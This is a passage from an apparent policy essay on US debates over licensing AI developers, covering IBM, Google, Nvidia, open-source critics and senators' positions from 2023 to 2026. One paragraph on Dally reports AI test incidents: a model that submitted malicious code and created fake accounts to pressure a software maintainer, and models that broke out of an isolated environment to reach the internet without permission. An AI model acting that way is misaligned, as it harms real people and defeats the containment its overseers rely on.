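The earlier comparison between a hiring tool and a joke generator avoids this problem because each company chooses a use in advance. With a general chatbot, the user chooses the use, and the company running it may not know what it is. A risk assessment based on intended use would therefore miss most of what people might do with the chatbot, and someone planning a fraud won't file an assessment.

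Montgomery's later comments did not solve this problem. In May 2024, Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President* quoted her as saying that algorithms for credit and for restaurant recommendations "are not fundamentally different", and that regulation should therefore depend on the use. Hirono had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact. An IBM-sponsored article in Nextgov (2023) recommended precision regulation for foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. It gave biased training data as an example of possible harm, which developers can look for more easily than a user's hidden intentions.

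Montgomery told Welch that companies should be accountable for AI they deploy that spreads false information about elections. If that includes companies that run general chatbots, they would need to know what their models could produce and limit it before anyone used them. In practice, this comes close to regulating the models' capabilities, which she wanted to avoid.

The gap is widest for the biological risks that Amodei described in July. Using AI to prepare a biological attack is already a crime, so another rule against that use would add little. Victims could sue only after the harm. Krishna told Armitage (2023) that the misuse of AI for terrorism and bioterrorism was "a good topic to worry about". Liability might persuade developers to test for such dangers, but IBM's proposals in May would not have required them to pass a test before release.

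### Google and the "Department of AI"

Google did not testify at the hearings, but it gave its view in June. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had asked for comments on how to hold AI systems accountable and received more than 1,400, according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. OpenAI and Microsoft called for a new national agency to license developers, while Google wanted to strengthen existing agencies.

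Google's comment, quoted in Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'*, proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach" in which a central body such as NIST would supply technical knowledge and each sector's regulators would oversee how companies used AI in that sector. Google explained that AI would raise different issues in fields such as finance and health care (Newsio, 2023). The central body resembles Montgomery's Center of Competence, since both would inform regulators without replacing them.

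Google ran a consumer chatbot, Bard, so IBM's focus on business clients cannot explain Google's view. Altman had also named Google among the few companies he thought should be regulated most strictly, so building the most capable models was not enough to make a company support a new agency. A company could prefer existing agencies and still support licensing, since an existing agency can require approval, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

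### From "potentially" to no licensing regime

In September, Krishna opposed licensing more firmly than Montgomery had. On September 13, the day after the subcommittee's third hearing, he joined the heads of Meta, Google and other companies at a forum on AI regulation hosted by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (Krishna, 2023), a statement from that month, set out three principles: regulate risk instead of algorithms, hold both creators and deployers accountable, and support open innovation. Under the third, he wrote, "We should not create a licensing regime for AI."

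He argued that licensing would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and could lead to regulatory capture. This would "cement the market power of a few players". Open-source developers made the same case, and IBM became one of their allies. Montgomery had barely touched on this argument in May, when she mainly argued that regulating the technology would hold back innovation and that a new agency would be slow and lack expertise.

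Krishna's statement went further than Montgomery's testimony, opposing licensing with no exception for high-risk uses. Her written testimony did not discuss government licenses, and when Graham asked her about them, she said that some tools might need one. IBM later attributed all three principles, including the opposition to licensing, to both his statement and her testimony.

Krishna also compared AI to semiconductors. The United States had never licensed the invention of new chips, he wrote, but regulated when, where and how people used them. This comparison supports his case against a license to develop AI. It is a weaker argument against a license to release a model, because the government already required licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China and defined those chips by their performance.

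### IBM's position in 2025 and 2026

IBM kept the main elements of its position, though Krishna asked for less new regulation than Montgomery had. In an interview from about May 2024, he compared regulating models to regulating dial-up modems in 1995 (Jacobino, *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*). He expected such rules to drive development offshore. The Daily Tribune (2025) printed his comparison with chips again in April 2025.

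In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (October 2025), Krishna regretted the failure of a Republican attempt to block state AI laws. He still wanted federal legislation, but when asked what it should contain, he pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection. In 2023, Montgomery had instead asked Congress for new duties, including impact assessments, and wanted federal rules to override state rules on similar matters. Blocking state laws without passing those duties would leave no AI-specific rules in their place.

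In 2026, Krishna also accepted some government review of models themselves. As officials examined models from Google and Microsoft for national security risks, he told Fox Business in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* that reviews were fine if they took "a few days or a few weeks". He objected to a "bloated bureaucracy". He still thought regulators should govern uses, as banking regulators did, but a security review assesses what a model can do before anyone settles on a use. He did not say whether the government should be able to block a model that failed, as it could if releasing a model required a license.

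On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order did not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Krishna welcomed it the same day in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026). The next day, he said at an event that the order had hit a "Goldilocks spot", with light regulation and no large bureaucracy, according to CEOInterviews, which transcribes executives' remarks.

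Krishna's comments on Europe show how far IBM's emphasis had moved. Montgomery had offered the draft AI Act as an example of precision regulation, and IBM later welcomed the finished law's risk-based approach. In November 2026, Krishna told IANS (*India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage*) that Europe had regulated AI so heavily that there was "no ecosystem at all". He did not name the Act or say which rules he blamed.

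## Nvidia: capabilities will spread whatever one country licenses

Nvidia designs GPUs, the chips that OpenAI and many other developers use to train and run their models. William Dally, its chief scientist, testified beside Smith in September that any national licensing scheme would face a problem because developers in other countries could build the same models without a license. He wanted licenses for AI services in high-risk fields such as medicine, but he thought governments would struggle to control who creates models.

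### The argument in four steps

Dally gave his premises in his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023). He drew the practical conclusion in a reply to Ossoff, which appears in the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154*. Together they make this argument:

1. AI methods and models spread easily. Researchers publish their algorithms, developers give away tools and whole models, and anyone can send software around the world "at the press of a button".
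2. No country or company controls a chokepoint, a scarce input that everyone else needs to build AI. American chips may be the most efficient and the easiest to use, but developers abroad have workable alternatives.
3. If one country restricts the creation of models, people will therefore create them somewhere else, and the best researchers may leave too.
4. A government can therefore regulate the use and deployment of models effectively, but not their creation.

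Ossoff had asked how any national rule could work when a dangerous model, once trained, is easy to move. Dally agreed that the parameters of even a very large model would fit on a large USB drive. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Someone who copies the parameters still needs powerful hardware to run the model, but can skip the expensive training.

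The USB drive example shows how a finished model can spread after someone steals or publishes it, but not that a developer in another country could have trained it. For that, Dally claimed separately that people could train models "in a data center anywhere in the world", which is true only if they can get enough chips.

The portability of models also weakens his conclusion. Ossoff asked how anyone could know what people were running on a device that was no longer online. Hartzog replied that there were limits to what anyone could know, and worried that a government trying to track everything would need surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Rules on use, like IBM's approach, are therefore unlikely to reach someone who has a copy of a model and hides what they use it for.

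In his written testimony, Dally proposed shared international norms and rules "with the participation of every major power", and thought that safety efforts would otherwise fail. Smith expected cooperation to be among like-minded governments, at least in the first years.

### Licenses for high-risk services

Dally wrote that driving, flying, medicine, banking and engineering all require licenses because they can cause serious harm, and that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". He added that less risky applications might need lighter licensing or regulation. He was more tentative when he spoke. In the September transcript, he says that high-risk services "could" face enhanced licensing and certification "when necessary".

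This license covers the use of a model, so the company offering the service would need it, not the model's developer. A company whose chatbot advises patients would have to satisfy medical regulators, and Dally cited the Food and Drug Administration's rules as an example. When Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Dally contrasted a model that determines a medical procedure, where an error could threaten a patient's life, with one that controls a building's temperature, where an error might waste some electricity.

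Dally's position was therefore close to IBM's, though he endorsed licensing more clearly than Montgomery had in May.

He also urged caution with the most capable models, whatever their use. He reserved the term "frontier" for future systems far beyond ChatGPT or Meta's Llama, and warned that they might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". He wrote that developers should not release them until they were safe, reliable and doing exactly what people wanted. He proposed no legal requirement to enforce this, and called the White House's voluntary commitments a solid start.

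Nvidia's own account of the hearing, Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, goes a little further and reports that Dally suggested making sure exceptionally large models are accurate and safe is "a natural role for regulators". A regulator could do this without controlling who trains a model. Dally's argument about creation is therefore a stronger objection to Altman's license, which covered development, than to the release license Smith described to Ossoff.

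Dally dismissed the fear of AI escaping human control as science fiction. Blumenthal answered that science fiction "has a way of coming true", and Dally recommended keeping a person between a model's output and any grievous harm. He had written that an AI system "can do only what we train it to do" and can affect only what its outputs are connected to.

The first half of that claim fits poorly with a test the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute's October report found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had supplied the internet connection, which is consistent with the second half of Dally's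 claim. But CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes an OpenAI test in which models broke out of an isolated environment and gained internet access without permission.

### Is there a chokepoint?

Near the end of the September hearing, Blumenthal compared AI with nuclear technology. The United States cooperates on nuclear safety even with some adversaries, he said, but does everything it can to stop American companies from helping Chinese or Russian nuclear programs. It does so partly by restricting sales of "chokepoint technologies" used in enrichment. The Biden administration took a first step with AI in October 2022 by blocking sales of some high-performance chips to China. Blumenthal asked the witnesses where to draw the line on hardware.

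Dally replied that in AI "there really isn't a chokepoint", because other companies in the United States, Asia and Europe also made chips that could run AI, and customers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would buy from them. He added that chips are useful mainly because of the software written for them. If chips from, say, Singapore became the standard, engineers everywhere would write software for them, and technological leadership would pass to Singapore. He wanted the government to weigh national security and misuse against the risk of losing the American lead, but did not ask for an end to export controls.

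The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical and hard to make. Whether chips are a chokepoint depends on how many suppliers can make good ones and how easily customers can switch.

Some of Dally's own evidence suggests that switching would be slow. In his written testimony, he put Nvidia's developer community at more than 4 million people, many of whom would have to adapt their software to a rival's chips. When Hawley later asked how an invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's supply chain, Dally answered in writing that the company would need alternative sources for "a wide range of components and services", but did not name any. A country with influence over such a supply chain might delay its rivals for years, even if the delay also encouraged them to build their own chips.

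Altman had relied on that kind of influence in May, when Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman pointed to the chip supply chain, the "limited number of competitive GPUs" and the government's power over the companies involved. He thought these gave the United States a workable way to set some international standards that other countries would have to join. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but conceded that the idea sounded impractical.

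Altman and Dally both wanted international rules, but Altman thought the United States could start by using its control over chips. If he was right, a developer who moved abroad to avoid a license might still need to accept American conditions to buy chips. That would weaken the third step of Dally's argument.

Smith answered Dally on different grounds. He accepted that Dally's concern deserved consideration, but said that companies and countries still had to be clear about how they wanted their technology used. He summarized the opposing view as "if we don't provide this to somebody, somebody else will", and said he did not want to look back in retirement and excuse something bad because another company would have done it anyway.

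This gives a company a moral reason to refuse a sale even when the buyer can go elsewhere, but it doesn't show that refusing will prevent the harm, which Dally disputed. Smith had also offered a factual reply a few minutes earlier. He said that the United States led the world in AI chips, cloud infrastructure and foundation models, and proposed export controls that would combine all three.

### Nvidia's interest in chip exports

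Nvidia earns more when more countries can buy its chips, and when Dally testified, American export rules already kept some of those chips out of China. Senators who saw chips as a chokepoint would have had a reason to tighten those rules. When Hawley asked which policies would keep the United States ahead in AI, Dally recommended keeping markets worldwide open to American firms.

Nvidia also benefits when models spread. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July 2026 that wider adoption of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*.

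Nvidia's commercial interest is a good reason to check Dally's claims against other evidence, and to ask about details he passed over, such as how far competing chips lagged behind. The same caution applies to Smith, whose company stood to gain from rules requiring licensed data centers. But Nvidia's interest doesn't make Dally's argument wrong. It rests on factual questions that people with no stake in Nvidia can investigate, namely whether other companies can supply good chips and whether developers abroad can match American models.

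### Export licenses in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's main dispute with Congress in these years was over export licenses, which a company needs before it can ship certain chips abroad. These licenses cover hardware, not the training, release or use of models, but Nvidia opposed tighter controls with largely the same argument Dally had made. The company increased its lobbying spending from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its lobbyists from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

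Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers of those chips, supported it. In December 2025 congressional leaders left the act out of the annual defense bill. Huang called the decision "wise" and the proposal "detrimental to the United States", as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

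In the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), Huang says he supports export controls and that American companies should get the best chips first. But he believed that restrictions had not slowed China and that Chinese customers would refuse deliberately weakened chips. Kennedy, who had questioned Altman and Dally in 2023, remained skeptical about selling advanced chips to China.

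In July 2026 Nvidia applied the same reasoning to models, joining Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others in a letter that warned lawmakers against "premature restrictions on open models" that would "drive innovation overseas", according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. Microsoft, which had argued for licensing at the hearing where Dally testified, now agreed with Nvidia about open models. In a statement to House members that December, Huang again defended open models but said that both open and closed models needed "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*.

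By then Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally. Huang conceded under oath on December 1 that some had, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He still argued that shutting Nvidia out of China would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market. Dally had given the same warning about Singapore, but Huawei was a real competitor.

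Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", and that obeying export rules was essential to national security (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports of smuggling and of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. If those reports are right, Chinese developers found ways around the controls and did not regard other chips as equal substitutes for Nvidia's. How much the controls slowed the spread of AI capabilities is a separate question.

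In September 2026, Nvidia and its competitor AMD reportedly pressed the Trump administration to have Congress drop some chip provisions from the defense bill and change others, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include three export-control measures, though Congress had yet to pass the bill. One would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Another would require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories. An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The week of December 4, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to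 use Nvidia's chip-location software so that the US government could audit where the chips were.

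## Startups and open-source advocates: licensing protects the companies already ahead

Startup investors, researchers and open-source developers had argued for months that licensing would cement the power of a few companies before Krishna gave the same warning in September. They suspected that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a rule that smaller competitors could not afford or obey. No small startup or open-source group testified at the three hearings, so these critics made their case in essays, open letters and other forums. Anthropic, the youngest of the five companies that testified, already had Google's backing, as Booker pointed out in May.

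### What the senators heard

The subcommittee still heard this objection, mostly in the last part of the May hearing. When Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman mentioned burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture. In Hendrix's transcript, Marcus describes rules that look like action but achieve little, so that "we just keep out the little players".

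Marcus still favored requiring government approval in advance. Moments later, Welch said that nobody builds a nuclear reactor without a license and that AI systems should be treated the same way. Altman called this a great analogy, and Marcus asked for checks both before and after deployment.

Booker found it "terrifying" how few companies controlled and affected so many lives, and he expected AI to make this worse. Altman expected only a few companies to lead, but he called the work of the open-source community "amazing" and said that there had to be enough providers to give consumers a choice. He also wanted society as a whole, through governments, to set the values and limits of AI systems. Marcus was more worried and feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies influence what people believe, using data that outsiders cannot inspect.

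Altman said the cost of training already kept the number of leading companies small. Critics complained that a license would add a legal barrier on top of the economic one.

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said it had missed the danger of monopoly. He said senators should be mindful of how rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger" and shut out competition. Four months later, he and Hawley still put licensing first in their framework, with conflict-of-interest rules to protect against regulatory capture.

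### The cost of approval

Much of the cost of a license does not depend on the applicant's size. Whether a developer had 20 employees or 200,000, it would have to pay people to run the four programs that the Blumenthal–Hawley framework required. A startup may also run out of money while it waits for a decision.

A fixed licensing cost would add proportionally more to the cost of training a cheaper model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million to train. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), estimated that a developer could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, for less than $1 million. The chip rental prices they cited put the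 cost between about $800,000 and $2.3 million. There was no AI licensing scheme whose costs anyone could measure, but if a license application cost $1 million, for example, it would add about 1 percent to the cost of training GPT-4 and between about 44 and 125 percent to the cost of training Falcon.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explained why a large company might welcome such costs. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he borrowed an idea from economists about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society, while "bootleggers" supported it because they made fortunes selling alcohol illegally once the legal sellers were shut down. Andreessen counted people who sincerely fear AI among the Baptists. His bootleggers were chief executives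 who would profit if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open source.

His main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking reform. Reformers wanted to end "too big to fail" banks, but in his account the big banks took control of the law and later became much larger. The law did not necessarily cause this growth, since several of those banks had already expanded during the financial crisis by buying failing rivals.

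Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the accusation more bluntly in October 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called AI licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. He said some large companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source.

The theory of Baptists and bootleggers can explain why a company supports a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is needed. Andreessen accepted this and wrote that both groups' arguments deserved consideration on their merits. He had an interest too, since his firm invests in AI companies that would have to follow the rules. Altman's later change of mind fits the theory badly. If OpenAI had wanted prior approval mainly to hold back competitors, it would have had more reason to support it in 2025, when it had more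 competitors, but that year Altman called such a system disastrous.

### Open weights and control over users

Amodei told the subcommittee that once developers publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), they can no longer monitor users or cut them off. Even a rich company that can pay for a license application cannot take back a published model, so an open-weight developer cannot meet a license condition that requires continuing control over users.

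Howard made this argument in a review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose co-authors included OpenAI employees. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to do harm. A company can limit misuse, he argued, only by keeping the model to itself and offering the public a narrow service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. An open model trained in exactly the same way and on the same data as a closed model that regulators had approved could "still never provide the same safety guarantees", he wrote, because anyone could fine-tune it, meaning train it further for their own purposes.

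The paper had suggested that developers might hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they could show deployment was safe. By Howard's reasoning, no open model could pass such a test.

His objection is weaker against some licenses than others. A publisher of weights could run all the pre-deployment tests in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and report the incidents it heard about, but it could not monitor copies running on other people's computers or do "know your customer" checks on their users, as Smith wanted.

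Howard's *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguished "release", which meant publishing a model's weights, from "deployment", which meant running the model inside a product or selling access to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly sold access and published the weights of few or none of their important models. A law aimed at release would therefore restrain only their open competitors. The license that Smith described to Ossoff was broader and would have covered GPT-4 even though OpenAI kept its weights private, but OpenAI would have found the conditions easier to meet than its open competitors would.

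OpenAI had given two reasons for keeping its models closed, safety and competition. Fortune (2023) quoted its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, as saying it would be a bad idea to open-source extremely powerful AI. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", because many companies wanted to do the same thing as OpenAI, but he expected the safety reason to grow stronger as models improved. His candor about competition gave critics some grounds for suspicion, though it doesn't make the safety reason false.

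Open-source advocates also argued that openness makes AI safer. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, told a House committee in June 2023 that outside researchers need access to models to find their faults. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he cited University of Maryland researchers who had used OPT, an open model from Meta, to develop a way to watermark AI-written text. He conceded that open systems can attract malicious users, and described measures such as restricting access to sensitive models.

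Delangue did not discuss government licensing in that testimony. He recommended "Responsible AI Licenses", which are terms of use that a developer can attach to its model without the government's permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that relying on a few closed models creates dangers of its own. If thousands of apps use the same model, one security flaw affects them all. If every employer screens résumés with the same model, an applicant rejected by one employer may be rejected by all of them.

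### The senators' letter about LLaMA

Blumenthal and Hawley had the opposite worry. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a language model with as many as 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers. Within days, the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. On June 6, three weeks after the first hearing, the two senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

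In their letter, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, the senators compare LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA also answered requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. The senators thought Meta should have foreseen the leak, and that it seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked how many researchers had received the model, what Meta had done to prevent misuse, and whether it had a policy for withholding models above a certain size or ability.

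The senators accepted much of the case for open-source AI. They wrote that open models let a larger community find and fix weaknesses, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms". They still favored control, at least at that stage of the technology, because a company can update a centralized model when people abuse it.

Their evidence showed that LLaMA had weaker safeguards than ChatGPT, but not that the leak had caused more harm. They acknowledged that the full scope of abuse remained to be seen. The uses they could cite included automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, while people had already misused ChatGPT for fraud and malware.

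The leak also exposed a gap in requiring a license only for public release. Meta had shared the full model with researchers but not offered it to the general public, so such a rule might not have applied. The security requirements Amodei proposed in July addressed the risk of leaks more directly, although he was thinking mainly of theft from a developer's own servers.

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment and that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the senators' letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak as "a threat made to open source" and accused them of a politics of intimidation (R Street Institute, *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*). The letter contained questions and criticism but proposed no penalty or ban.

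### Who advises the regulator

Even if small companies could afford a license and open-weight developers could meet its conditions, a new agency would still have to set those conditions. It would need staff who understood advanced models, and in 2023 many people with that knowledge worked for the companies it would regulate.

In May, Blumenthal drew on his years as a prosecutor and as Connecticut's attorney general to warn that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". Altman had recommended that companies help write the safety standards and keep them up to date.

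According to R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, Thierer observed that established companies often write AI regulation, because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. Howard quoted a comparison by Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford and former member of the European Parliament. She wrote that people would laugh the head of JPMorgan out of the room if he told Congress that finance was too complicated for lawmakers and that banks should set their own rules against money laundering.

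Narayanan and Kapoor thought the lobbying for licensing could itself be seen as regulatory capture. A license would also help its holders in later debates, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand what the newest models could do.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in an October 29, 2023 post reproduced by DailyAI that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and trying to capture AI regulation. He predicted that if regulation destroyed open-source AI, a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control what people read and watch.

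Hassabis is an odd name on that list, at least on licensing, because Google had told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing agencies to a new one. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the outcome. In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley noted his statement that open models were key to Meta's commercial success. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) described technology leaders on both sides as lobbying for rules that would favor them. That December, Meta and IBM formed the AI Alliance to promote open AI development, which gave IBM, an opponent of licensing, a partner with large open models of its own.

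The framework's conflict-of-interest rules address only part of this argument. They could stop officials from taking jobs at companies they had just licensed, but the agency would still lack knowledge that only companies have. To get it, the agency would need higher pay, independent laboratories or a legal right to inspect models.

### Would small developers be exempt?

Supporters of licensing, including Altman, replied that most small companies would never need a license because their models would fall below the threshold. They said the companies that did need one could easily afford it.

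Howard argued that the exemption would protect a startup only until it became a serious competitor. The startup could build models freely as long as they were weaker than the best. Once it tried to match or beat the leading companies, Howard wrote, it would have to ask for permission, and an unelected board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

This answer weakens the argument about cost, since a company that can spend $100 million on training can also pay for lawyers and tests. But the board might still refuse or delay a newcomer, and the answer doesn't help an open-weight developer, which can't promise to control its users, however much it spends.

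Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the exemption would also shrink with time. Between 2012 and 2019, they wrote, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

If the threshold stayed at the same ability level, more and more small developers would reach it. If the regulator raised it, people could build models without a license that the regulator had once considered too dangerous to allow without one. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time". A supporter could answer that this time would be valuable if society used it to prepare.

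The two authors claimed that licensing would be impossible to enforce and would concentrate the market. An unenforceable rule could still keep honest startups out if they obeyed it while malicious developers ignored it, which would be the worst result for both competition and safety.

The framework offered small companies less than Altman had promised. It covered developers based on the type of model they made or how people used it and did not mention company size, so a ten-person company making facial recognition software would have needed a license. Some people objected to the exemption because it would leave too many models unlicensed. Brookings, a Washington research institute, published an argument that licensing alone was not enough to oversee large language models, especially if it covered only the most capable ones.

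### What the critics wanted instead

The critics did not agree on an alternative to licensing, and Andreessen wanted the least new law. He wrote in the essay, posted on the website of his firm a16z, that using AI to steal from a bank or create a bioweapon was already a crime, and that governments should use AI to prevent such crimes. The objection to IBM's proposals also applies here, since punishing someone after a biological attack would be too late.

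Howard proposed more preventive measures. Like IBM, he wanted to regulate high-risk uses of AI. He would have required companies to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks before some connections. He also suggested securing the equipment an attacker would need. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he reasoned, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

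Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, disagreed with both men about where rules should apply. In a written statement to one of Schumer's Senate forums, *AI Insight Forum* (2023), he warned that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into "AI's gatekeepers". But he also wanted binding rules for small companies and open-source developers, and he advised being skeptical of claims that the law should regulate only applications.

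Surman gave the example of a mental health company that adapts another developer's model into a chatbot, which then gives users harmful advice. Some faults, such as bias or a tendency to invent facts, may come from the original model, and its developer is usually better placed to correct them. He therefore favored dividing responsibility among the companies involved. He also warned that some powerful companies used talk of openness as a facade. He thought the law should treat a small nonprofit differently from a large company that publishes models as part of its business strategy.

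People with very different politics could agree on a general defense of openness. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the autumn of 2023, drew 1,821 signatories, including LeCun, Ng, Narayanan, civil rights advocates, academics, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and staff of Hugging Face and the French startup Mistral. The signatories warned that rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" could concentrate power, but they did not mention licensing and acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should release open models.

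### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) turned its objection into a lobbying program for "little tech", its term for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, discussed how to leave startups room to experiment and avoid regulatory capture that would entrench the big companies. The firm also re-released the conversation *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which Andreessen argued that open markets should shape AI's future. In January 2026, one of the firm's podcasts discussed whether to regulate the use of AI or its development, according to the podcast index StationLM.

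Meta still defended open models, though with more reservations. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence. A year later, Meta joined Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft in signing the letter in defense of open models. In 2023, open-source advocates had accused Microsoft, among other companies, of trying to shut them out.

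Hugging Face's business still depended on developers who publish their models. Its chief executive appeared on an Andreessen Horowitz program episode about "the fight over open source AI" and the future of competition. The firm lists the episode on its page for Ben Horowitz.

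## Which positions the senators took up

Thirteen senators spoke at the May hearing, which Blumenthal had opened to the whole Judiciary Committee. Only Graham and Welch explicitly called for licensing. Durbin and Booker wanted a new agency but did not say it should issue licenses, and most of the others raised doubts or discussed other subjects. Blumenthal and Hawley later put licensing at the top of their framework, although neither had called for it in his May opening statement.

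### For a license or a new agency

Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, reasoned from the example of social media. In Hendrix's transcript of the May hearing, Graham lists statutes, lawsuits and agencies as three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product. Section 230 had shielded social media companies from many lawsuits. He described a mother who tells a company three times that people are bullying her child on its app, gets no response, and cannot sue after the child's suicide. He thought that AI had no statute or agency of its own, but that people harmed by it might be able to sue.

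Graham's model for an agency was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He pointed out that two friends cannot simply decide one day to build a nuclear power plant, because the commission controls how companies build plants and issues the licenses. He also liked the example because nuclear technology had produced both the atom bomb and a possible answer to climate change. He wanted a similar agency for AI, "more nimble and smarter than Congress", with the power to grant and revoke licenses.

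A reactor needs approval earlier than the airliner in Smith's comparison. The commission has traditionally required a permit to build a reactor and a license to run it. For AI, that would mean a license to train a model and another to release or use it. Graham did not say this explicitly, but he asked Altman about licensing the tools OpenAI was "creating" and asked Montgomery about a license to "produce" them, which suggests he had development in mind.

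Altman agreed with Graham at once, but Graham wanted to avoid repeating the harms of social media, while Altman was worried about future systems. A law written as Altman proposed might have done nothing about an AI product that harmed a child in 2023. Graham also warned that any scheme would have to deal with China, which was doing its own AI research.

Welch also used the nuclear comparison. After serving in both the House and the Senate, he had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency". He cited as precedents the commissions Congress created when railroads were harming farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. He and Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had introduced bills for a digital commission the year before, and he planned to try again. He wanted the agency to cover social media as well as AI.

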